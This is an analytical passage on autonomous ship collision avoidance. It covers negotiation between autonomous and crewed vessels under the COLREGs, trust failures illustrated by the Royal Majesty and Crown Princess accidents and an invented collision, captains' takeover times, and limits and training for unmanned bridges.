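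Giving failure a utility of 0 is also questionable, because a ship that can't reach agreement can still avoid a collision by itself. If the autonomous ship gave up after three minutes and turned 30 degrees to starboard, the ships would pass about 1.6 miles apart, farther than under any of the offers. The autonomous ship's utility counts only collision risk and ignores deviation from its route, so by that measure it should prefer failure to every offer. It would have a reason to negotiate if its utility also penalized deviation.

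### What the bargaining added

Without a turn, the ships would have passed 0.77 miles apart. The 30-degree turn in the captain's first reply would have increased this to 1.26 miles, more than the one mile that Wang and colleagues require. Two more rounds of bargaining added 0.09 miles, or about 160 metres, so nearly 85% of the improvement came from getting the crewed ship to turn at all.

A single message might have achieved as much as the talks. The autonomous ship could have said it was standing on and asked the other ship to give way, or sounded the five short blasts that the COLREGs provide for such doubts. Wang and colleagues did not test either alternative. They report that passing distance rose steadily during the talks. The captain's offers did rise, but the autonomous ship's demands fell from 1.45 miles to 1.35.

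The time spent negotiating can cancel this small gain. Each minute of delay reduces the passing distance from a 35-degree turn by about 0.06 miles. If the turn starts more than about 1.4 minutes into the encounter, the ships pass closer than they would have if the crewed ship had turned 30 degrees at once. The full exchange has twelve messages, and the officer has to send five of them before the ships agree. If each takes half a minute, the passing distance would be 1.19 miles.

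The simulation includes none of this delay. Wang and colleagues say the calculations usually take less than a second, but they left out the time needed to send messages.

None of the six offers includes a start time for the turn, either, although the message format has a field for it. The same omission contributed to the misunderstanding between Florida and Chou Shan. In the worked encounter, the agreed 35-degree turn keeps the ships a mile apart only if the crewed ship starts turning within about five and a half minutes.

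The evidence for the method comes from this encounter and two others. In the second, the autonomous ship had to give way, but the stand-on ship unexpectedly turned to port. The autonomous ship had planned to turn 23.5 degrees, but turned 53.5 degrees once it learned what the other ship was doing. The ships exchanged information but did not bargain. The message format that Wang and colleagues specify only allows turns of up to 45 degrees, so the autonomous ship could not have announced its final choice.

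In the third encounter, the ships meet head-on, and Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard. The autonomous ship plans to turn 26 degrees and asks the crewed ship to turn too. The crewed ship refuses and demands that the autonomous ship turn 40 degrees. They agree that the autonomous ship will turn 31 degrees and the crewed ship will not turn. This is safe in the simulation, but it lets the crewed ship avoid its duty under Rule 14 by refusing to turn.

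A licensed captain from the research team decided what the crewed ship did in these tests. That is better than having software control both ships, but someone on the team is likely to answer promptly and take the autonomous ship's messages seriously, and officers on ordinary ships may do neither. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that officers' attitudes to risk and compliance with the rules vary, and call for tests with people. The tests included no wind, current or third ship.

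### What keeps the two ships to a bargain

The model by Wang and colleagues has no variable for trust. It takes for granted that the officer answers, believes what the autonomous ship sends and turns as agreed. One could add a probability k that the officer will keep the bargain. The agreement would then be worth

k × (utility if the officer turns) + (1 − k) × (utility if the officer does not).

If k is low, the autonomous ship would do better to stop negotiating and prepare its own manoeuvre. It could learn k from experience, as it learns reserve values, but it will meet most officers only once. In a single encounter, the only direct evidence of k is whether the other ship turns.

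Crewed ships often lack the computers to take part in automated negotiations. In *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, Mahipala, Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore have the unmanned ship use a probability model to predict how the crewed ship will respond. They tested the method in simulation. It relies less on the officer's promises and more on a model of how officers behave, which may be wrong about a particular officer.

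The officer also has to trust the autonomous ship to keep its course and speed. Rule 17 requires this at first, but the ship never commits to it in its messages. The officer gets little else in return, because the autonomous ship makes concessions only by asking for less.

Neither side would gain much by breaking this bargain, so it needs little enforcement. Turning 30 degrees after promising 35 would save the crewed ship very little and, if it turned at once, would still leave the ships 1.26 miles apart. The autonomous ship could hardly prove the difference within a few minutes, but it could more easily check whether the crewed ship had turned at all. *Improving stand-on ship's situational awareness* (2020) describes a method that identifies when a give-way ship begins to turn, works out from its manoeuvrability what velocities it could reach, and judges whether a conflict remains. The stand-on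 ship can then respond to what the other ship is doing, whatever it promised.

Even a reliable promise doesn't change either ship's duties under the COLREGs, which have no provision for agreements by VHF, as Professional Mariner's *VHF use under COLREGS* points out. By contrast, the American rule for ships meeting on inland waters applies "unless otherwise agreed". On the open sea, Rule 2 allows ships to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but saving fuel or sparing a ship a 71-degree turn would not normally qualify. The permission to break the rules that Hu and colleagues' ships give each other would therefore have no legal force there.

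One objection to rigid rules is that they sometimes produce very inefficient manoeuvres, and that two ships harm nobody by agreeing on something better. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and suggests that language models acting as captains could negotiate according to the ships' handling and tasks. A small ship might give way to a large container ship whatever the COLREGs required. Local customs like those of the Norwegian ferries show that such arrangements can suit everyone who knows about them.

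If two ships privately agree on an exception to the COLREGs, the officer on a third ship may not know about it and would wrongly expect them to follow the rules. Software could in principle send the agreement to every ship in range, but many would lack the equipment to receive it.

Bargaining could also become a habit. A watchkeeper who reported to CHIRP, the incident-reporting scheme, described a "continuous chatter of vessels making agreements" and said such agreements had increased hugely over ten years. If every autonomous ship opened an encounter by suggesting how many degrees to turn, officers might come to see giving way as something to bargain over.

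Bargaining over how far the give-way ship turns avoids most of these problems, as long as every option satisfies the COLREGs. There is more reason to negotiate when the rules leave something open, for example when several ships meet and two of them each have reason to stand on. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm for communication between ships that produced unambiguous solutions in simulations where the COLREGs allowed different interpretations. They also say that this increased navigators' trust, but simulated ships alone could not show that.

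### A deadline for the talks

Negotiation can take longer when it is unclear which vessel should give way, though. In *Asynchronous Distributed Collision Avoidance With Intention Consensus for Inland Autonomous Ships*, Tran, Lauvås and colleagues (2025) had three small uncrewed craft in Trondheim harbour exchange planned tracks until the plans were compatible. Two of the craft came no closer than about 15 metres when the order of priority was clear, but passed about 10 metres apart when both had the right to stand on. Tran and colleagues attribute the closer pass to longer negotiations, which delayed the avoiding action. They describe only one run of each kind, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that negotiation may take longest in the encounters where it is most needed.

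In the six-ship simulations, which of two ships with equal priority gave way also depended on whether all the ships waited for one another's updates or sent their own whenever they were ready. An officer on a nearby crewed ship could not have predicted from the rules which one would give way.

*A Decentralized Negotiation Protocol for Collaborative Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Akdağ, Tran and colleagues, 2024) addresses another practical problem, which is that ships from different makers will use different algorithms. Its protocol lets these ships negotiate, with each adjusting how much it favors itself over the others. The researchers tested it in simulation and on the water, again with only machines negotiating.

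Messages can also fail to arrive. When Tran and colleagues gave each update a 5% chance of being lost, safety declined. At that rate, if nothing were resent, all twelve messages in the exchange Wang and colleagues designed would arrive only 54% of the time. Resending helps, but no number of acknowledgements can make both ships certain that the last one arrived, so a safe procedure has to work even if one ship thinks they have agreed and the other doesn't.

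When communication fails, the ships designed by Tran and colleagues can revert to avoiding collisions without shared plans. An autonomous ship that negotiates with an officer needs the same option and must use it while there is still room to turn. The table shows how much room there is in the worked encounter. The last two columns give the passing distance in nautical miles if only the ship named in the heading turns to starboard, again assuming an instantaneous turn.

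| Minutes elapsed | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Crewed ship turns 35° | Autonomous ship turns 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 1.35 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| 3.7 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| 5.5 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.24 |

The closest approach comes after 9.4 minutes, but the talks have to end long before that, and three minutes is a reasonable deadline. Every offer should state the deadline and when the turn is to begin. If the officer has accepted a turn by the deadline, the crewed ship starts it at once. If not, the autonomous ship sends one last message to say that the talks are over.

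From then on, each ship follows the COLREGs as if they had never spoken. The crewed ship must still give way, by as much as its officer judges necessary. The autonomous ship holds its course and watches the radar. If the crewed ship has not begun to turn when the range falls to two miles, after 3.7 minutes, the autonomous ship treats this as a failure to act, which allows it to manoeuvre under Rule 17, and turns 30 degrees to starboard.

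The officer might begin a 30-degree turn to starboard at the same moment, perhaps because the last message never arrived. The ships would then pass 1.59 miles apart, so neither fallback makes the other fail.

Forty seconds is very little time to see whether a loaded ship has started to turn. The remedy is to start negotiating sooner. Wang and colleagues allow negotiations to begin at six miles. These ships would have been that far apart about nine minutes before the start of the encounter they present. Starting then would give an officer time to read a message, check the radar and reply. The crewed ship would also have time to give way without being asked, and the autonomous ship would have to wait long enough to see whether it did.

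## How trust breaks down at sea

A negotiation deadline protects two ships when talks fail, but it can't help an officer who trusts a machine too much to notice a problem. Trust breaks down when someone trusts the other party more or less than its performance warrants and acts differently as a result. If an officer believes a faulty position but also takes a compass bearing, the officer has misjudged the system, but trust has not broken down. A collision alone doesn't prove a breakdown, because the crew may never have seen the other vessel and so neither trusted nor distrusted it.

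Trust can break down in four ways. People may overtrust their own ship's system and leave its errors uncorrected. They may undertrust it and take control needlessly, or too late to do it well. Two ships may each manoeuvre based on a wrong prediction of what the other will do. Finally, a surprise may damage trust even after the fault that caused it has ended. To recognise any of these, an investigator has to find out what people believed as well as what the ship did, but public accounts of accidents with uncrewed vessels rarely cover people's beliefs.

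### Seventeen miles off course

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of overtrust. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure on 9 June 1995. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. The receiver marked these positions as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark. Wind and sea pushed the ship sideways by about half a mile an hour. The next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about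 $7 million.

The receiver's only warning was one second of chirps, followed by the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the external alarm. The officers read the position from that screen every hour, and all testified that they had not seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant.

Two checks should have revealed the error, but both relied on the data they were meant to check. The master had the officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the position from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also estimating, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical. During earlier GPS problems, the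 map had jumped about and this alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had probably learned that silence meant the GPS was working.

The officers then missed a series of cues. The chief officer saw a radar echo where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes should have been, but did not confirm it by eye. The echo was probably from a different buoy that marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that it had come into view. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and then blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Somebody had also left the depth alarm at zero instead of three metres. The usual setting might have given a warning 40 minutes before the grounding.

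The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service had persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position. That trust was appropriate when the GPS worked normally, but not when it was running without its antenna. The U.S. Coast Guard took roughly the view that this was bad seamanship. In 1998 it rejected a recommendation for special training on such systems, replying that the officers had not performed their duties properly and that existing standards, if followed, would prevent such accidents. The second officer's false report supports this view. But bad seamanship seems an incomplete explanation, because three officers and the master all failed to notice the letters on the screen, and the hourly plotting shows that they thought they were checking.

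The same fault could disable a collision avoidance system. If the system located other ships by comparing their AIS positions with its own ship's GPS position, it would show every nearby ship 17 miles from its true position. Radar would still show them correctly, because it measures their distance and direction from the ship carrying it.

### A takeover that made things worse

On 18 July 2006 the cruise ship Crown Princess was leaving Florida at about 20 knots, with only about eight metres of water under its keel. According to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the autopilot could not hold a steady heading, and the captain remarked, "We're wandering all over the place". The captain and the second in command adjusted the autopilot's settings and left the bridge while the heading was still swinging. Two minutes later, the second officer saw the turn indicator showing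 a fast turn to port, switched off the autopilot and took the wheel.

The officer meant to turn the wheel to starboard but turned it 10 degrees to port. Over the next 40 seconds the officer swung it from side to side, as far as 45 degrees to port, faster than the rudders could follow. About a minute after the takeover, the ship leaned 24 degrees. People and furniture slid across the decks, and the accident injured 298 people, 14 seriously.

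This is only partly a case of undertrust, because the officer had good reason to distrust the autopilot. It was steering badly, partly because its settings were meant for rough seas and the water was calm. The NTSB blames the wheel commands and says the officer should have put the wheel amidships and slowed the ship, but it does not criticise the decision to switch off the autopilot.

No investigation seems to have documented a collision caused by an officer overriding a collision avoidance system that was working properly. The closest example is the fictional remote operator described earlier, whose needless turn cut the passing distance from 1.10 miles to 0.42. Such overrides may go unrecorded, since a close pass leaves no accident to investigate.

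### False expectations between ships

On 25 April 2024 the tanker Apache, carrying 129,000 tonnes of crude oil, struck and sank the trawler Serinah in Scotland's Firth of Clyde. The trawler's three crew escaped to a liferaft. Baird Maritime's *Assumptions led to tanker and trawler collision in Firth of Clyde* summarises MAIB's findings. MAIB criticised both vessels for a prolonged failure to take effective action, Riviera reports. The people on the tanker expected the fishing boat to move, according to BBC News' *Tanker and fishing boat collided after crews failed to act*. Such an expectation is hard to disprove in time, because the other boat may still turn while it has room.

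Both of those vessels had crews, but crewed vessels have also begun to collide with uncrewed ones. The information published so far does not show that trust was involved in these collisions. On 19 September 2025 the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 in a wind farm off eastern England. MAIB opened an investigation, as Riviera reported. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a similar accident, possibly the same one, without naming the vessels. The crew were reportedly heading into the sun's reflection and did not see the uncrewed vessel, which lay low in the water and sank at once. If so, they had no expectations about what it would do. It would be more useful to know whether the uncrewed vessel detected them, and whether its software or its operator predicted that they would turn.

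The US Navy's accidents with autonomous boats are also hard to classify. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift as the second approaches at high speed. In another test weeks earlier, a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes the accidents to software faults, while TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) adds communication failures and human error. These accounts don't include what the people in charge expected the boats to do. The support boat's captain may have trusted the autonomous boat too much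 or just been working near it when it failed.

### Two defensible decisions and a collision

An invented encounter shows how false expectations could arise between an officer and a machine. The officer's ship is heading north at 15 knots. An autonomous ship heading east at the same speed approaches from the officer's port side, so the autonomous ship must give way. If neither turns, it will cross ahead and they will pass 0.28 nautical miles apart.

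The designers of the autonomous ship wanted it to make one obvious turn instead of several small ones, and to avoid turning for ships that might soon change course anyway. So it waits until a 60-degree turn to starboard would leave a passing distance of only half a mile. The officer doesn't know any of this, and has a group of fishing boats close to starboard. The table assumes instantaneous turns and gives distances in nautical miles.

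| Minutes elapsed | Distance apart | Passing distance if the autonomous ship turns now | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.97 | 1.73 | The autonomous ship detects the other and waits. The officer holds course. |
| 2 | 3.26 | 1.38 | Nothing changes, and the officer expects a turn soon. |
| 4 | 2.56 | 1.03 | The officer begins to doubt that the other ship has detected anything. |
| 5 | 2.21 | 0.85 | The officer flashes the doubt signal with a lamp and gets no answer. |
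| 6 | 1.86 | 0.67 | The officer turns 30° to port to pass behind the other ship. |
| 7 | 1.47 | 0.01 | The autonomous ship, still using the officer's old course, predicts 0.50 and turns 60° to starboard. |
| 8 | 0.97 | – | The ships are on exactly opposite courses. |
| 10 | 0.01 | – | They collide. |

Either turn alone would have been enough, with the ships passing 0.75 miles apart if just the officer had turned and half a mile apart if just the autonomous ship had. Together, the turns pointed the ships at each other with a closing speed of 30 knots. The autonomous ship turned when it no longer needed to because its software took more than a minute to confirm by radar the officer's new course, which AIS had already reported.

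The officer can defend the turn to port. After six minutes without any sign of a turn, the other ship appeared not to be taking action, so Rule 17 allowed the officer to act. The rule discourages a turn to port only if circumstances admit another choice, and the fishing boats made a starboard turn dangerous. The autonomous ship's delay is harder to defend, because Rule 16 requires early action. But the rule gives no figure for "early", and the planned turn was large and would have kept the ships half a mile apart.

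The autonomous ship could have prevented the collision by turning 45 degrees after two minutes. The ships would have passed 0.98 miles apart, and the officer would have seen the turn long before losing confidence. The collision would also have been prevented if the officer had learned from an intent message, before the sixth minute, that the autonomous ship would turn 60 degrees to starboard at the seventh and pass behind the officer's ship. The officer could then have held course.

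The officer could also have prevented the collision by sounding two short blasts when turning to port. The autonomous ship was 1.86 miles away, just within the typical range of a large ship's whistle. If it had recognised the signal and held its course, the ships would have passed 0.75 miles apart.

The encounter also shows the advantage of a starboard turn. An officer who cannot tell whether an autonomous ship is about to turn needs a manoeuvre that is safe either way. Without the fishing boats, the officer could have turned 60 degrees to starboard at the sixth minute, and the ships would have passed 0.67 miles apart if the autonomous ship did nothing and 1.39 miles apart if it turned as planned.

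### Distrust that outlasts the fault

Suppose the officer avoids a collision by turning hard at the last moment, and the owner corrects the software the next day. The officer has no way of knowing this, and at the next meeting with an autonomous ship may act after four minutes instead of six, although the ship would now have turned in time. The officer may also distrust other makers' ships, because they look the same from a distance.

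The invented rule used earlier for a supervisor's trust illustrates how long such an effect could last. Under that rule, one failure cuts trust from 0.80 to 0.48, and nine good encounters bring it back to about 0.80. A remote operator might supervise nine encounters in a day, but an officer who meets an autonomous ship once a month would need nine months.

No accident report seems to document distrust at sea that outlasted its cause. In an experiment by Poornikoo and colleagues, trust fell after a malfunction, but to prove that distrust outlasts its cause, researchers would need to repair the fault, tell some participants about the repair, and keep measuring trust. They would also need to distinguish excessive distrust from sensible caution, because a supervisor is right to stay wary after one unexplained failure if the cause is still there.

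### How long it takes to take over

When an autonomous system can't resolve an encounter or a person loses confidence in it, whoever takes over has to understand the encounter before they can steer safely. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified captains how long they need after a call to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The researchers treated an ordinary ship as a kind of autonomous system because, from the captain's point of view, it runs by itself until an officer calls for help.

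The captains' answers averaged 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 minutes for routine calls, with maximums of 10 and 30 minutes respectively. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. The table applies these figures to the original worked encounter, in which the ships come closest after 9.4 minutes.

| Time the captain needs | Distance apart when the captain is ready, if the call comes at the start | Distance at which the call must come for the captain to be ready at two miles |
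|---|---|---|
| 2.9 minutes (average, emergency) | 2.2 miles | 2.9 miles |
| 6.1 minutes (average, routine) | 1.3 miles | 3.9 miles |
| 10 minutes (longest, emergency) | Closest approach has passed | 5.1 miles |
| 30 minutes (longest, routine) | Closest approach has passed | 11.6 miles |

A system designed for the average captain will call many others too late. Calling earlier would cause more false alarms, because the prediction is less certain at five miles than at three. A captain who gets up for several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next call.

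These times are recollections and may be wrong by minutes. Collision avoidance was the most common type of emergency among those the captains found most stressful. Captains have handled such situations many times, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called them too late in these cases. Captains said that the officer's handover was effective in 27 of 37 such emergencies, but that the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment were effective in only 18. On an empty bridge, the equipment would be the only source of information.

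Remote operators still have to understand the encounter, even though they don't have to walk to the bridge. In their experiment, Veitch and colleagues gave people 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. The researchers set those limits themselves, so the results don't show how long a safe takeover needs. Watching passively for 30 minutes instead of five affected participants' boredom but made little difference to their performance. An analysis by Shyshova and colleagues, cited in a review by Song and colleagues, found that takeovers on automated ships often last longer than expected.

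Lack of skill may be a bigger problem than lack of time. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that operators will seldom need to intervene once automation matures, and will therefore lose their skills and their "ship sense". The second officer of Crown Princess was already on the bridge and took the wheel immediately, but did not gain control of the ship.

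A remote operator cannot take over a ship if the data link has failed. The Dutch research institute MARIN concluded that remotely operated ships on inland waterways must keep a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless they have a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

In June 2026 the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation company Avikus and the classification society ABS agreed to study how a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could sail with nobody on its bridge for part of a voyage (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). The bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage. The aim is to save labour as well as improve safety, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned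 Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Avikus expects the conditional unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the MASS Code.

Wróbel and colleagues compare a similar arrangement to unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds. The comparison makes the idea seem less radical, but an engine fault does not involve another crew who may react to what the ship does.

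Polaris will use data from its own crews, including how quickly people respond, to work out where the boundary between an attended and an unattended bridge should lie. These data are a better basis than recollection, provided the companies plan for the slowest responses and not the average. If the ore carrier and an approaching ship each make 15 knots, the distance between them can shrink by half a mile a minute, or by five miles before a captain who needs ten minutes is ready.

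Such meetings are rare in light traffic, but they come with no more warning. Suppose the system detects a stationary small fishing boat only when it is three miles ahead. The ore carrier will reach it in 12 minutes. An average captain would have about nine minutes left to act and the slowest only two, and the ship takes a long time to turn. The conditions for leaving the bridge empty therefore need to include how far away the sensors can detect small boats in the current sea and weather, as well as how many ships are nearby. The system must also be able to avoid the boat by itself if nobody comes to the bridge.

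### Limits, training and explanations

Stated operating limits address overtrust by marking the conditions beyond which a system's good record is no longer a reliable guide, but they only help if people keep to them. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel whose mission was extended under commercial pressure, although the marine team was worried about the weather. The people involved seem to have understood what the vessel could do, but the extension took it beyond its planned limits, and it capsized in busy water on the way home.

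A system must also detect when it has left its limits and alert people unmistakably. After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them, and systems that compare positions from independent receivers. These measures would have addressed the fault directly. But adding alarms is not a general solution. MAIB warned in its 2025 annual report, quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*, that "humans do not make good monitors" and that crews are often reluctant to use alert functions at all.

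Training on failures could help with both overtrust and clumsy takeovers. Students on the standard four-day course for the Crown Princess's navigation system practised dealing with a system failure only if there was time. The cruise company Holland America Line later built simulator exercises from real incidents, changing the details so that officers would not recognise them. The NTSB called for mandatory training with a test of proficiency, but it gave no figures showing that trained officers take over more safely. It also found no deficiency in the second officer's training or background that could explain the wrong turns of the wheel. Practising sudden takeovers in a simulator might have prevented those turns, but a classroom course on the software probably would not have.

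The case for explaining a surprise afterwards rests mostly on reasoning rather than tests. Jose and colleagues tested explanations of manoeuvres the system was about to make, not of failures it had already had. To restore the right amount of trust, an explanation would have to cover what happened, whether anyone has fixed the cause, and when it could happen again. If the cause remains, the explanation should leave the officer trusting the system less in those conditions, because always reassuring people would replace undertrust with overtrust.

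A system can generate explanations only for failures it detects. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty could not have indicated why the ship was off course, because its data showed the ship on course. In such cases, an investigator has to explain the failure, which may take months.

An explanation sent to the ship's owner also doesn't help the officer who met the ship at sea. After the invented encounter, that officer would need to know that the machine had detected their ship all along and was waiting for its half-mile limit. Owners could publish such explanations through a scheme like CHIRP. Officers who had not yet met the ship could then learn how long it waits and plan for the delay.
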